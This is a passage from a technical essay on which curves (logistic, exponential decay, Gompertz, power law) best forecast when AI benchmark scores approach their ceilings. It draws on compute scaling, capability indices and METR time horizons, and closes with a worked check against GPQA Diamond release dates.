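In these two formulas, m is the exponent and D a constant. The closing rate is m/t, which falls towards zero. With m = 1, the error halves between year 2 and year 4, again by year 8, and again by year 16. The curve has no inflection point and approaches the ceiling more slowly than any exponential. It also depends on which date counts as year zero, which the data may do little to determine.

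### From compute to time

Researchers who train models often plot scores against training compute, the number of calculations used in training, and not against dates. They usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. Lukas Finnveden's essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) points out what exponential decay means on such an axis. If the remaining error decays exponentially in the logarithm of compute C, then

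c − p = E exp(−k ln C) = E / C^k

because exp(ln C) is simply C. Exponential decay in log compute is a power law in compute. Finnveden made the argument with the model's loss on the axis, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss, measured from its own minimum, is related by power laws to compute, data and model size, so the same reasoning carries over to each of them.

The next step is to bring in time. If compute grows exponentially, C = C₀ exp(gt), and the power law becomes

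c − p = (E / C₀^k) exp(−kgt)

This is exponential decay in time, with a closing rate of kg. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which puts g between 1.39 and 1.79. If k is 0.3, for example, halving the remaining error requires about ten times as much compute, which developers would reach in 1.3 to 1.7 years.

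The exponential decay in error depends on compute continuing to grow exponentially. If compute grew by a fixed amount each year instead, error would follow a power law in time as well as in compute, and would eventually fall much more slowly.

Better training methods can also change the relationship between compute and scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes S-curves in log compute, fitted to the upper edge of scores on six benchmarks. For four of the six, the curve from earlier models remained accurate for later ones. On mathematical reasoning, the upper edge kept moving up, so later models got higher scores from the same compute. Scores on such a benchmark rise faster over time than compute growth alone would imply.

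The same substitution turns other compute curves into familiar time curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for correct answers. They modelled the pass rate R as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the asymptote and C_mid the compute at which the model has made half the total gain. With exponentially growing compute, this is a logistic in time with r = Bg. Khatri and colleagues also show that at high compute the formula reduces to A − D/C^B, a power law. Theirs is the compute version of the result that a logistic ends as exponential decay.

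Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) use a Gompertz curve, although they do not call it that, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Scores on some of their benchmarks bent upwards at low compute, which a plain power law for accuracy cannot do, so they used −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy above chance. If compute grows exponentially at rate g, this is a Gompertz curve in time with a = αg. When they fitted it to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, the average error over twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points.

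A curve's meaning depends on the quantity on its horizontal axis. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) report that average error shows "exponential decay" as the loss falls, not as time passes. Their formula, combined with their power law for loss, also gives a Gompertz curve in log compute.

Khatri and colleagues found that a curve suited only to the last stretch of a training run can overestimate the ceiling when it is fitted to earlier data. One of their runs levelled off at a pass rate near 65 percent. They fitted a power law to the part between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), and it predicted an asymptote of 100 percent. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 74 percent. The S-curve predicted 64.5 percent from either range. An exponential-decay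 curve in time can also overestimate the ceiling. If scores follow a logistic curve and the data come from its middle, an exponential fit with a free asymptote will tend to put the asymptote too high.

A power law can also arise from exponential decay with no change of axis. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) suggests that training loss may follow a power law because it is a sum of many parts that decay at different rates. Benchmark error could be a similar sum. Suppose three groups of tasks contribute equally to the remaining error, with half-lives of three months, one year and four years. After two years, the slowest group makes up almost three-quarters of the error that is left, and the total is shrinking much more slowly than at first. With many groups and a suitable spread of rates, the total closely follows a power law. An exponential curve for the total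 error therefore assumes that the unsolved tasks have fairly similar half-lives.

### Plots that straighten the curves

Readers can check a published fit by transforming the scores so that the assumed curve becomes a straight line. For a logistic, the logit, ln(p/(c − p)), plotted against time is a line with slope r. For exponential decay, the logarithm of the remaining error, ln(c − p), plotted against time is a line with slope −k.

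The next table shows both transformations of scores from two made-up benchmarks with a ceiling of 100 percent. Scores on the first follow a logistic curve with r = 1, and scores on the second follow an exponential-decay curve with a half-life of one year.

| Year | Logistic: score | Logit | Log error | Exponential decay: score | Logit | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.00 | −0.69 | 50.0 | 0.00 | −0.69 |
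| 1 | 73.1 | 1.00 | −1.31 | 75.0 | 1.10 | −1.39 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 2.00 | −2.13 | 87.5 | 1.95 | −2.08 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 3.00 | −3.05 | 93.8 | 2.71 | −2.77 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 4.00 | −4.02 | 96.9 | 3.43 | −3.47 |

Through year 2, the two curves' scores are never more than two points apart, which is within the usual noise. By year 4, the exponential-decay curve has 3.1 points of error left and the logistic has 1.8. The difference is clearer in the transformed columns. The logistic's logit rises by exactly 1 each year, while its log error falls by 0.62, then 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. On the exponential-decay curve, the log error falls by 0.69 every year, while the yearly rise in the logit shrinks from 1.10 to 0.73.

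To test a claimed logistic, a reader can take the dated scores, subtract the floor, use the forecaster's own ceiling and plot the logits over time. If the latest points fall further and further below a straight line, scores are approaching the ceiling more slowly than the logistic predicts. To test a claimed exponential decay, a reader can plot the log errors over time. If the latest points drop below a straight line, the error is shrinking faster than the curve predicts.

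A wrong ceiling can produce the same bends in the logit plot. Suppose scores follow a logistic towards a true ceiling of 95 percent, but the reader assumes 100. The logit then can't exceed ln(95/5), or 2.94, so the plot flattens even though the logistic was the right curve. In *Logistic Growth Model*, a classroom exercise, Lipkin and Smith (2004) tell students to adjust the ceiling until the logit plot is as straight as possible. This is a reasonable way to estimate a ceiling when there are good grounds for using a logistic. But the straightness of the line is then weak evidence for the logistic, because the ceiling was chosen to produce it.

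Points near the ceiling also scatter more on the logit scale. On a 198-question test, going from 99 right answers to 100 raises the logit by 0.02, but going from 189 to 190 raises it by 0.12. A single question may therefore cause a kink in the last two or three points.

Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-curve in log compute with a straight line for reinforcement learning. Both explained more than 99 percent of the variation on average within the fitted range, because the plateau usually appears only late in training. A fit can also be useful when the logit doesn't rise in a straight line. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted a power law in compute to the logit of accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

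The last column of the table below gives the straightening plot for each curve.

| Curve | Assumption | Inflection point | Approach to the ceiling | Straight-line plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | The odds grow by a constant factor per year | Half the ceiling | Exponential, with twice the closing rate it had at half the ceiling | ln(p/(c − p)) against time |
| Exponential decay | The remaining error shrinks by a constant proportion per year | None | Exponential, with an unchanged closing rate | ln(c − p) against time |
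| Gompertz | The score's proportional growth rate decays exponentially with time | About 37 percent of the ceiling | Exponential, with 1.44 times the closing rate it had at half the ceiling | ln(ln(c/p)) against time |
| Gaussian cumulative | The yearly gain in score follows a bell curve | Half the ceiling | Faster than exponential | Φ⁻¹(p/c), the inverse of Φ, against time |
| Power-law error | The remaining error shrinks by a constant proportion each time the elapsed time doubles | None | Slower than exponential | ln(c − p) against ln(t) |

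## Why would benchmark scores follow an S-curve?

Suppose a model solves every task whose difficulty is below its capability and fails the rest. Its score is then the share of tasks below that capability level. As models improve, the score follows the cumulative distribution of task difficulty. If most tasks are moderately difficult and few are very easy or very hard, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S-curve.

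### How the spread of difficulties shapes the curve

Suppose the difficulties of a benchmark's tasks form a bell curve and the best model's capability rises by one standard deviation a year. If it starts two standard deviations below the average difficulty, the best score goes from 2 percent to 16, 50, 84 and 98 percent in successive years. The score slows down at the end, even though capability keeps growing at the same speed, because few tasks are at the difficulty levels models are then reaching.

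Other distributions of task difficulty produce other curves. If every level of difficulty has the same number of tasks, the score rises in a straight line until it reaches the ceiling. If each level has half as many tasks as the one before, the remaining error halves with each step up in difficulty, and the score follows an exponential-decay curve. The logistic curve comes from a distribution that resembles a bell curve but has more tasks at the extremes.

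Scores plateau partway up when a benchmark's tasks fall into two separate clusters of difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses 170 software and research tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a skilled human between 1 and 30 seconds, and most of the others take more than 4 minutes. If models had a sharp limit on the length of task they could solve, their score would stall near 39 percent while that limit rose from 15 seconds to 4 minutes. That rise is four doublings, which would take more than two years at the pace METR measured. A curve fitted to scores from those years would put the asymptote near 40 percent.

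Benchmark designers can also remove the lower half of the S. METR notes that HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam filtered their problems against the best models of the day. If problem difficulties follow a bell curve and the filter keeps only the harder half, the frontier score starts at zero. If frontier models then improve by one standard deviation of that bell curve each year, the score reaches 68 percent after the first year and 95 percent after the second. Like an exponential-decay curve, this one has no slow start and no inflection point, but it approaches the ceiling faster.

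Real models have no sharp limit, and they fail some easy tasks while solving some hard ones. This makes the S-curve wider but keeps its general shape. If the chance of solving any one task also follows a Gaussian cumulative curve as capability rises, and this curve is as wide as the spread of difficulties, the score still follows a Gaussian cumulative curve, about 41 percent wider than before.

The argument only works if roughly the same tasks are hard for different models. This holds in METR's data, where different models' results on the tasks have an average correlation of about 0.73. The time humans need for a task also accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in average success rates.

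Whether difficulties form a bell curve depends on the scale. Task lengths on SWE-bench Verified look roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. If the length of task that models can handle grows exponentially, its logarithm grows steadily, and the score should follow a Gaussian cumulative curve. But the shape depends on who estimates the lengths. METR found that the benchmark's annotators gave shorter times than METR's own contractors needed, and the gap was largest for the easiest tasks. Using the contractors' times would move the short tasks closer to the long ones and narrow the bell curve.

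### One capability scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues did not time any tasks. They inferred both the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks from the scores, with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The logit of a model's score is α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and each extra unit of capability adds α to the logit.

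The formula comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It originally gave one person's chance of answering one question correctly. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. The slope α therefore reflects how widely task difficulty varies within a benchmark, and it is steeper when the tasks are closer in difficulty.

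The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A model with scores on both an easy and a hard benchmark helps put the two on one scale, which lets the researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. They used no release dates or compute figures in the fit. When they plotted capability against release date, the frontier rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

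If frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the formula becomes

score = σ(0.55α(t − t₀))

where t₀ is the date on which frontier capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. This is a logistic curve in time with r = 0.55α. The climb from 10 to 90 percent takes ln(81)/r years, which is about 8 years for a slope of 1 and 2 years for a slope of 4. Over the interval for the trend, the first figure ranges from 6.6 to 9.8 years and the second from 1.6 to 2.4.

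Epoch AI now publishes the results of this approach as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives the number of models as 264. Judging by the two fixed models, one unit in the original paper equals about 24 ECI points.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, or roughly 2 and 5 in the paper's units. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, frontier models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. At that pace, frontier models would pass 50 percent on both benchmarks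 at the same time, but going from 20 to 80 percent would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off for benchmark designers. Questions of similar difficulty separate models well, but only within a narrow range of capability. Varying the difficulty widens that range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. A steep curve also leaves forecasters with few data points. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models set a new frontier in 21 months. At that rate, an eleven-month climb would contain about seven record scores.

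The formula predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It is less accurate where developers have different priorities. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability would suggest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests geographic knowledge from images, Gemini models tended to score above their predictions, and several Claude models scored below theirs. The frontier score on a coding benchmark can therefore jump when a model that specializes in coding takes the lead, even if general capability has grown no faster than before.

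Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Nearly all scores on these benchmarks are low, so they come from the flat bottom of the curve and contain little information about its midpoint. If the difficulty estimate is too high, t₀ will be too late, and so will every date a forecaster calculates from it.

### Time horizons and the chance of success

Time horizons have units that are easier to interpret. To estimate them, METR had skilled professionals complete most of its tasks against the clock and ran each model about eight times on every task. It then fitted a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

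p = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, L is how long the task takes a human, H is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope. When L equals H, the chance of success is 50 percent. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Over the whole period, the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days (95 percent interval 166 to 240), although researchers dispute how fast it has grown since 2024.

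Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler rule. For every minute that a human would need, the model runs the same risk of making an error that ruins the attempt. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, calls this a constant hazard rate. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task then has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-hour task, because it has to get through two such hours. In general,

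p = 2^(−L/H)

Both models describe how success falls with task length for a given AI model. For a benchmark forecast, the task stays the same and the horizon grows. If H = H₀ exp(gt), METR's formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + (L/H₀)^β exp(−βgt))

which is a logistic curve in time with r = βg. Ord's becomes

p = exp(−(L ln 2 / H₀) exp(−gt))

which is a Gompertz curve with a = g. These two time curves are derived here from the published models, and neither paper fits them to benchmark scores. The next table gives the chance of success on a single task as the horizon doubles, with METR's slope β set to 1.

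| Horizon compared with task length | METR's logistic (percent) | Ord's constant hazard (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 6 | Below 0.01 |
| One quarter | 20 | 6 |
| Half | 33 | 25 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 |
| 2 times | 67 | 71 |
| 4 times | 80 | 84 |
| 8 times | 89 | 92 |
| 16 times | 94 | 96 |

The two curves differ far more at low scores than at high ones. Under Ord's rule, a task sixteen times longer than the horizon is practically impossible, while the logistic gives the model about a 1 in 17 chance of completing it. Near the ceiling, the remaining error on both curves halves each time the horizon doubles. Ord's curve reaches any given high score about half a doubling sooner, which is roughly 100 days at METR's measured pace.

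Ord added exponential curves to METR's charts for six models and judged by eye that they fitted about as well overall as the logistic, despite having one free parameter instead of two. He called for a formal test. One of METR's findings slightly favors the logistic. The task length a model completes 80 percent of the time is 4 to 6 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon, while Ord's rule implies a ratio of 3.1. The logistic can match the observed range with slopes between about 0.77 and 1. After four doublings, the score is 90 percent at a slope of 0.77 and 94 percent at a slope of 1.

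A constant hazard could still hold for each task. In a footnote, Ord notes that some tasks may carry more risk per minute than others. Averaging over these tasks makes success fall more slowly with length than it would on any single task. He says that averaging over people of different ability may have the same effect. Human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would imply about 6 percent. People may also be better at recovering from their mistakes.

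A benchmark score averages over tasks of many lengths. Suppose a third of the tasks are as long as today's horizon, a third are a quarter as long and a third are four times as long. With METR's formula and a slope of 1, the average score is 50 percent today and 91 percent after the horizon doubles four times, compared with 94 percent if every task were as long as today's horizon. The long tasks then account for nearly three-quarters of the remaining error.

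This derivation assumes that β is the same for every generation of models, although METR estimated it separately for each one. If newer models had steeper or shallower curves, the score would no longer be logistic in time. METR's results support a roughly constant slope, because the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50 percent horizon. But METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates like 95 percent with confidence, so the evidence for either formula is weakest near the ceiling.

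The capability scale and the time horizon also agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60 percent of the models with both measurements, then tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85 percent of the variation. Each additional unit of capability corresponded to a horizon about 40 times longer, so steady growth in capability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. This is why both approaches lead to a logistic curve in time. The current ECI includes METR's time horizons among its benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence now than in 2025.

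### Training loss as a measure of capability

Researchers who train their own models have another measure of capability in the training loss, which falls smoothly as compute grows. They usually predict benchmark scores in two steps, first fitting loss to compute and then fitting the score to the loss with an S-curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula for the second step, which amounts to

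score = floor + range × σ(b(l₀ − loss))

Here l₀ is the loss at which the score is at the midpoint of its range, and b sets the steepness. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same form, following Meta's method for its Llama 3 models. The paper fits a separate curve for each benchmark, using the loss on that benchmark's material.

The spread of question difficulties may also explain this S-curve. A model gets a multiple-choice question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option. It reaches that point early in training on some questions and only at a very low loss on others, and the score counts the questions on which it has reached it.

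Gadre and colleagues (2024) fitted an exponential curve relating benchmark error to loss. On that curve, each further drop in loss removes more error than the last, so scores can flatten only because the loss is approaching its minimum.

That minimum can also keep scores below the asymptote of an S-curve. Suppose b is 10 and the lowest loss a training method can reach is 0.2 below l₀. The score then levels off at σ(2), or 88 percent of its range, even though the fitted S-curve continues to 100 percent. More compute would not raise the score further, but a better training method might. A forecaster who assumes the score will follow the S-curve to the top also assumes that loss can fall far enough.

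Loss does not always predict benchmark scores well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several cases where it fails and cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that accuracy on multiple-choice questions depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, because a model is scored on the option it ranks first. Two models with the same loss on the correct answers can therefore have different scores.

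Other researchers fit scores directly to compute without using the loss, as Krajewski and colleagues did in 2025 with the Gompertz form described earlier. The 2026 review reports that a law with two parameters can work for a single training method, provided the model already scores above chance. Bu and colleagues also fitted an ordinary S-curve to the raw HellaSwag scores and describe it as similar to their power law for the logit. They list earlier work that found S-curves in initial training and reinforcement learning.

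The reinforcement learning results of Khatri and colleagues are some of the cleaner evidence for an S-shape because they come from individual training runs. The researchers tested each run on the same 1,000 problems every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem, so differences between developers, prompts and testing software cannot have produced the bend. But the researchers left out the earliest, low-compute part of each run to make the fits more stable, so their results are better evidence for the upper bend of the S than for the lower one.

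### How much of the S-shape is assumed?

Ho and colleagues chose the S-shape in advance. They assumed that scores rise roughly in line with capability until a benchmark becomes too easy, and they used a logistic function to smooth the corners where the line flattens at the top and bottom. They also cited earlier evidence that scores follow roughly this shape with increasing compute and over time.

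With a single benchmark, their formula would fit any scores perfectly, because the researchers could set each model's capability to the logit of its score. Several benchmarks make the formula testable, because one capability number then has to fit all of a model's scores. The fit used 253 free parameters (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus two to fix the scale) for 1,324 scores. Its success is evidence that a single scale works fairly well, but much weaker evidence that the curve is logistic.

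In an appendix, Ho and colleagues replace the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent. The line explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores and the logistic 86.4 percent, though the logistic fit slightly better on another standard measure. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both.

The two curves give very different forecasts near the ceiling. If capability grew steadily, the line would reach the ceiling without slowing down. If the curves have the same slope at 50 percent, the line reaches 100 percent when the logistic has reached only 88. Even this 12-point gap is barely larger than the typical error, which helps explain why the data could not distinguish the curves. These results therefore support a bounded curve with a fairly straight middle, but leave open its shape near the ceiling.

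A shared formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, even if it is shifted or stretched. On any benchmark, the logistic treats the gains from 50 to 73 percent and from 88 to 95 percent as equal steps in capability. That may be roughly right for a benchmark with a smooth spread of difficulties. On a benchmark with a cluster of very hard tasks, the second step could require a much larger gain in capability than the first.

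### Capability has no natural unit

The zero point and the size of a unit on these scales are conventions. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the two fixed points of the ECI may change, and the index has no maximum. These conventions don't affect comparisons of rates, just as measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius does not change which of two warming periods was faster.

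The more serious difficulty is that the scores do not determine whether equal distances on the scale represent equal gains in ability. Define a new capability scale C* = exp(C) and a new difficulty scale D* = exp(D). The formula becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (D*/C*)^α)

and predicts exactly the same scores as before. On the old scale, frontier capability rises by a constant 0.55 units a year. On the new one, it grows by 73 percent a year. The second formula has the same form as METR's, with difficulty in place of task length and capability in place of the horizon. The data cannot show whether "steady" or "exponential" is the right word for this progress.

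Researchers usually choose the scale on which the trend looks straight. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time horizons before testing for a change in the pace of progress, because the trend is approximately linear on that scale. On the original scale, even a trend with a constant doubling time would appear to speed up.

The choice of curve also affects distances on the scale, including the gaps between models that score near the ceiling. Suppose a model scores 99 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1. A logistic curve puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while a Gaussian cumulative curve with the same steepness at 50 percent puts it 3.7 units above.

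A straight line on the ECI is therefore poor evidence that ability is growing by equal amounts each year. But changing the ability scale doesn't undermine a score forecast, provided the predicted scores stay the same. The forecast needs a scale on which frontier ability changes predictably and a benchmark curve that has the assumed shape.

### When capability growth speeds up

A logistic curve in time also requires capability to grow at a constant rate throughout. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the trend and found that growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year around April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. Their method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. Later figures from Epoch AI show a larger difference, with growth of 6 points a year for frontier models without extended reasoning and 14 for reasoning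 models.

Suppose growth switches from 6 to 14 points a year just as the frontier score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope reaches 50 percent. The score takes 21 months to climb from 10 to 50 percent, then nine months to reach 90 percent. The upper half of the curve is more than twice as steep as a symmetric logistic predicts, so a forecaster who fitted a logistic to the first half would expect the score to reach 90 percent a year later than it does.

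Part of the measured acceleration could come from the choice of benchmarks. Many recent ones test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. An index with more of these tests may show a larger jump than models made on other kinds of task. For example, scores on reasoning problems might rise faster than the old trend implied, while scores on factual recall might not.

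A slowdown would instead make the upper half of the curve longer and flatter than the lower half. Changes in the pace of capability growth are most likely to affect benchmarks with shallow slopes, because their scores take longer to rise. If capability grows 14 points a year, the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes about a year and a half with ARC-AGI's slope and almost four years with WeirdML's.

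## How far does the choice of curve move the date of a high score?

Suppose the frontier score on a benchmark with a ceiling of 100 percent rises from 20 to 60 percent in one year. A straight line and four of the curves described above all reach 80 percent within the same six months, but the dates when they reach 99 percent span more than four years.

### One benchmark, five curves

Once the forecaster has fixed the ceiling, each curve has two unknowns, so two scores determine it completely.

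On the logistic curve, the odds grow by a constant factor. They are 20/80, or 0.25, at year 0 and 60/40, or 1.5, at year 1, so they grow sixfold a year. A score of 90 percent has odds of 9, which is 36 times the starting odds. Since 36 is 6 × 6, the score gets there at year 2. The other dates need logarithms:

95 percent: odds of 19, or 76 times the start, at ln(76)/ln(6) = 2.42 years

99 percent: odds of 99, or 396 times the start, at ln(396)/ln(6) = 3.34 years

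On the exponential-decay curve, the remaining error starts at 80 points and halves every year. The score reaches 90 percent at year 3, when the error is 10 points, and 95 percent at year 4, when it is 5. Reaching 99 percent means cutting the error to 1 point, which takes ln(80)/ln(2), or 6.32 years.

The next table gives the year in which each curve reaches four high scores.

| Curve | 80 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |
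|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Gaussian cumulative | 1.54 | 1.94 | 2.27 | 2.89 |
| Logistic | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.42 | 3.34 |
| Gompertz | 1.72 | 2.38 | 3.00 | 4.42 |
| Exponential decay | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.32 |

All five curves pass through the same two points, but with different slopes. The logistic curve speeds up from 29 points a year at year 0 to 43 at year 1, while the exponential-decay curve slows from 55 to 28. A forecaster who picks exponential decay therefore assumes that the fastest progress is over, although the two scores give no evidence of that.

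The gap between the dates then widens because every curve except the line gets flatter. At 90 percent, the logistic gains 16 points a year, so a one-point difference in score shifts the date by about three weeks. At 99 percent, it gains 1.8 points a year, and the same difference shifts the date by almost seven months. On the exponential-decay curve at 99 percent, the shift is about 17 months.

Power-law error, which is not among these five curves, gives much later dates, and they depend heavily on when progress is assumed to have begun. If it began one year before the first score, the error halves each time the elapsed time doubles, and the score reaches 90 percent at year 7, 95 percent at year 15 and 99 percent at year 79. If it began two years before the first score, the score reaches 90 percent at year 4.75 and 99 percent at about year 24. Few people would forecast a benchmark this way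 from two scores, but a power law is consistent with both.

### Starting from higher scores

The curves predict much closer dates for a high score when they are fitted to scores near the ceiling. Suppose the score is 80 percent at year 0 and 90 percent at year 1, again with a ceiling of 100 percent.

| Curve | 95 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Gaussian cumulative | 1.83 | 3.37 |
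| Logistic | 1.92 | 3.96 |
| Gompertz | 1.96 | 4.13 |
| Exponential decay | 2.00 | 4.32 |

Excluding the straight line, the dates for 99 percent now span less than a year, compared with almost three and a half years in the first example. The logistic and exponential decay dates are only about four months apart because the two curves are almost the same near the ceiling.

Measurement error has a larger effect on the date when the data are late. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around 2 to 3 points. If the second score in this example had been 88 or 92 percent instead of 90, the logistic date for 99 percent would be 5.3 or 3.0 years, respectively. That range of more than two years is over twice the spread between the four flattening curves. In the first example, changing the score of 60 percent to 58 or 62 gives a logistic date of 3.5 or 3.2 years, a range of only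 0.3 years.

The choice of curve is the main concern when forecasting from scores in the middle of the range, while noise matters most near the top. More data points help with noise, but they help less with choosing a curve if they all come from the middle, where the logistic and the Gaussian are nearly identical.

### Moving the ceiling

All of these dates are based on an assumed ceiling of 100 percent. If the ceiling is 92, the odds in the first example become 20/72 at year 0 and 60/32 at year 1, so they grow by a factor of 6.75 a year. A score of 90 percent has odds of 90/2, or 45, which is 162 times the starting odds. The logistic reaches 90 percent at ln(162)/ln(6.75), or 2.66 years, instead of 2.00, and it never reaches 95 percent.

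The next table repeats the first example with four ceilings.

| Ceiling | Logistic: 80 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent | Exponential decay: 80 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 98 | 1.57 | 2.08 | 2.65 | 2.04 | 3.17 | 4.53 |
| 95 | 1.61 | 2.26 | Never | 2.11 | 3.55 | Never |
| 92 | 1.66 | 2.66 | Never | 2.21 | 4.42 | Never |

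Lowering the ceiling by eight points delays a score of 80 percent by six weeks on the logistic curve and 11 weeks on the exponential-decay curve. It delays a score of 90 percent by eight months on the logistic curve and 17 months on the exponential-decay curve. The delay grows as the target score gets closer to the ceiling, and becomes infinite when the target equals the ceiling.

A lower ceiling also places early scores further along the curve. A score of 60 is 60 percent of the way to a ceiling of 100 but 65 percent of the way to a ceiling of 92. The fitted growth rate therefore rises slightly (from a factor of 6 to 6.75 on the logistic). In the middle of the range, this faster growth nearly offsets the effect of the lower ceiling, so the dates for 80 percent barely move, but it does not do so near the top.

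Even with late data, a forecast can be wrong because it assumes the wrong ceiling. If the true ceiling is 98 percent, any curve that predicts a date for 99 percent is wrong, however well it fits scores between 80 and 90. The next section covers how often real ceilings fall short of 100 percent.

### A test on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond offers a check against real dates. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 Turbo, released on November 6, 2023, at 43 percent, the highest score in its table for models released that year. On Epoch AI's *o1* page, that OpenAI model has 77 percent and a release date of December 17, 2024, which is 407 days later. (Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)* page gives 42 percent for the earlier model. Using that figure would move the dates for 90 percent by little more than a week.)

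With a guessing floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 100, the two scores rescale to 0.24 and 0.693, and a score of 90 rescales to 0.867. The three forecasts of 90 percent work out as follows:

Straight line: the score gained 34 points in 407 days, so another 13 take 156 days.

On a logistic curve, the odds rose from 18/57 to 52/23 in 407 days, a factor of 7.16. To reach 65/10, they need to rise by another factor of 2.875, which takes 407 × ln(2.875)/ln(7.16), or 218 more days.

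The error fell from 57 points to 23 in 407 days, a factor of 2.48. If it keeps decaying exponentially at the same rate, the further drop to 10 points, a factor of 2.3, will take 407 × ln(2.3)/ln(2.48), or about 374 days.

Starting from December 17, 2024, the straight line reaches 90 percent in May 2025, the logistic curve in July, and exponential decay in late December. The floor affects only the logistic date, because the line depends only on the number of points gained and exponential decay only on the distance to the ceiling. Failing to subtract the floor would move the logistic date to mid-September.

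Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page lists a score of 93 percent and a release date of November 18, 2025. The first model above 90 percent on Vals AI's list came out in the same month. The line was therefore six months early, the logistic almost four months early and exponential decay more than five weeks late.

The apparent advantage of exponential decay does not extend to a score of 95 percent. The first model above that score on Vals AI's list was a February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 95.45 percent.

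| Score | Straight line | Logistic | Exponential decay | First reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | January 2025 | January 2025 | February 2025 | April 2025 at the latest |
| 90 percent | May 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 | November 2025 |
| 95 percent | July 2025 | December 2025 | November 2026 | February 2026 |
| 99 percent | September 2025 | December 2026 | October 2028 | Not yet |

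The logistic curve's date for a 95 percent score was one to two months too early, and exponential decay's was eight to nine months too late. The Gompertz curve, which lies between them, was about two months too early for 90 percent and about two months too late for 95 percent.

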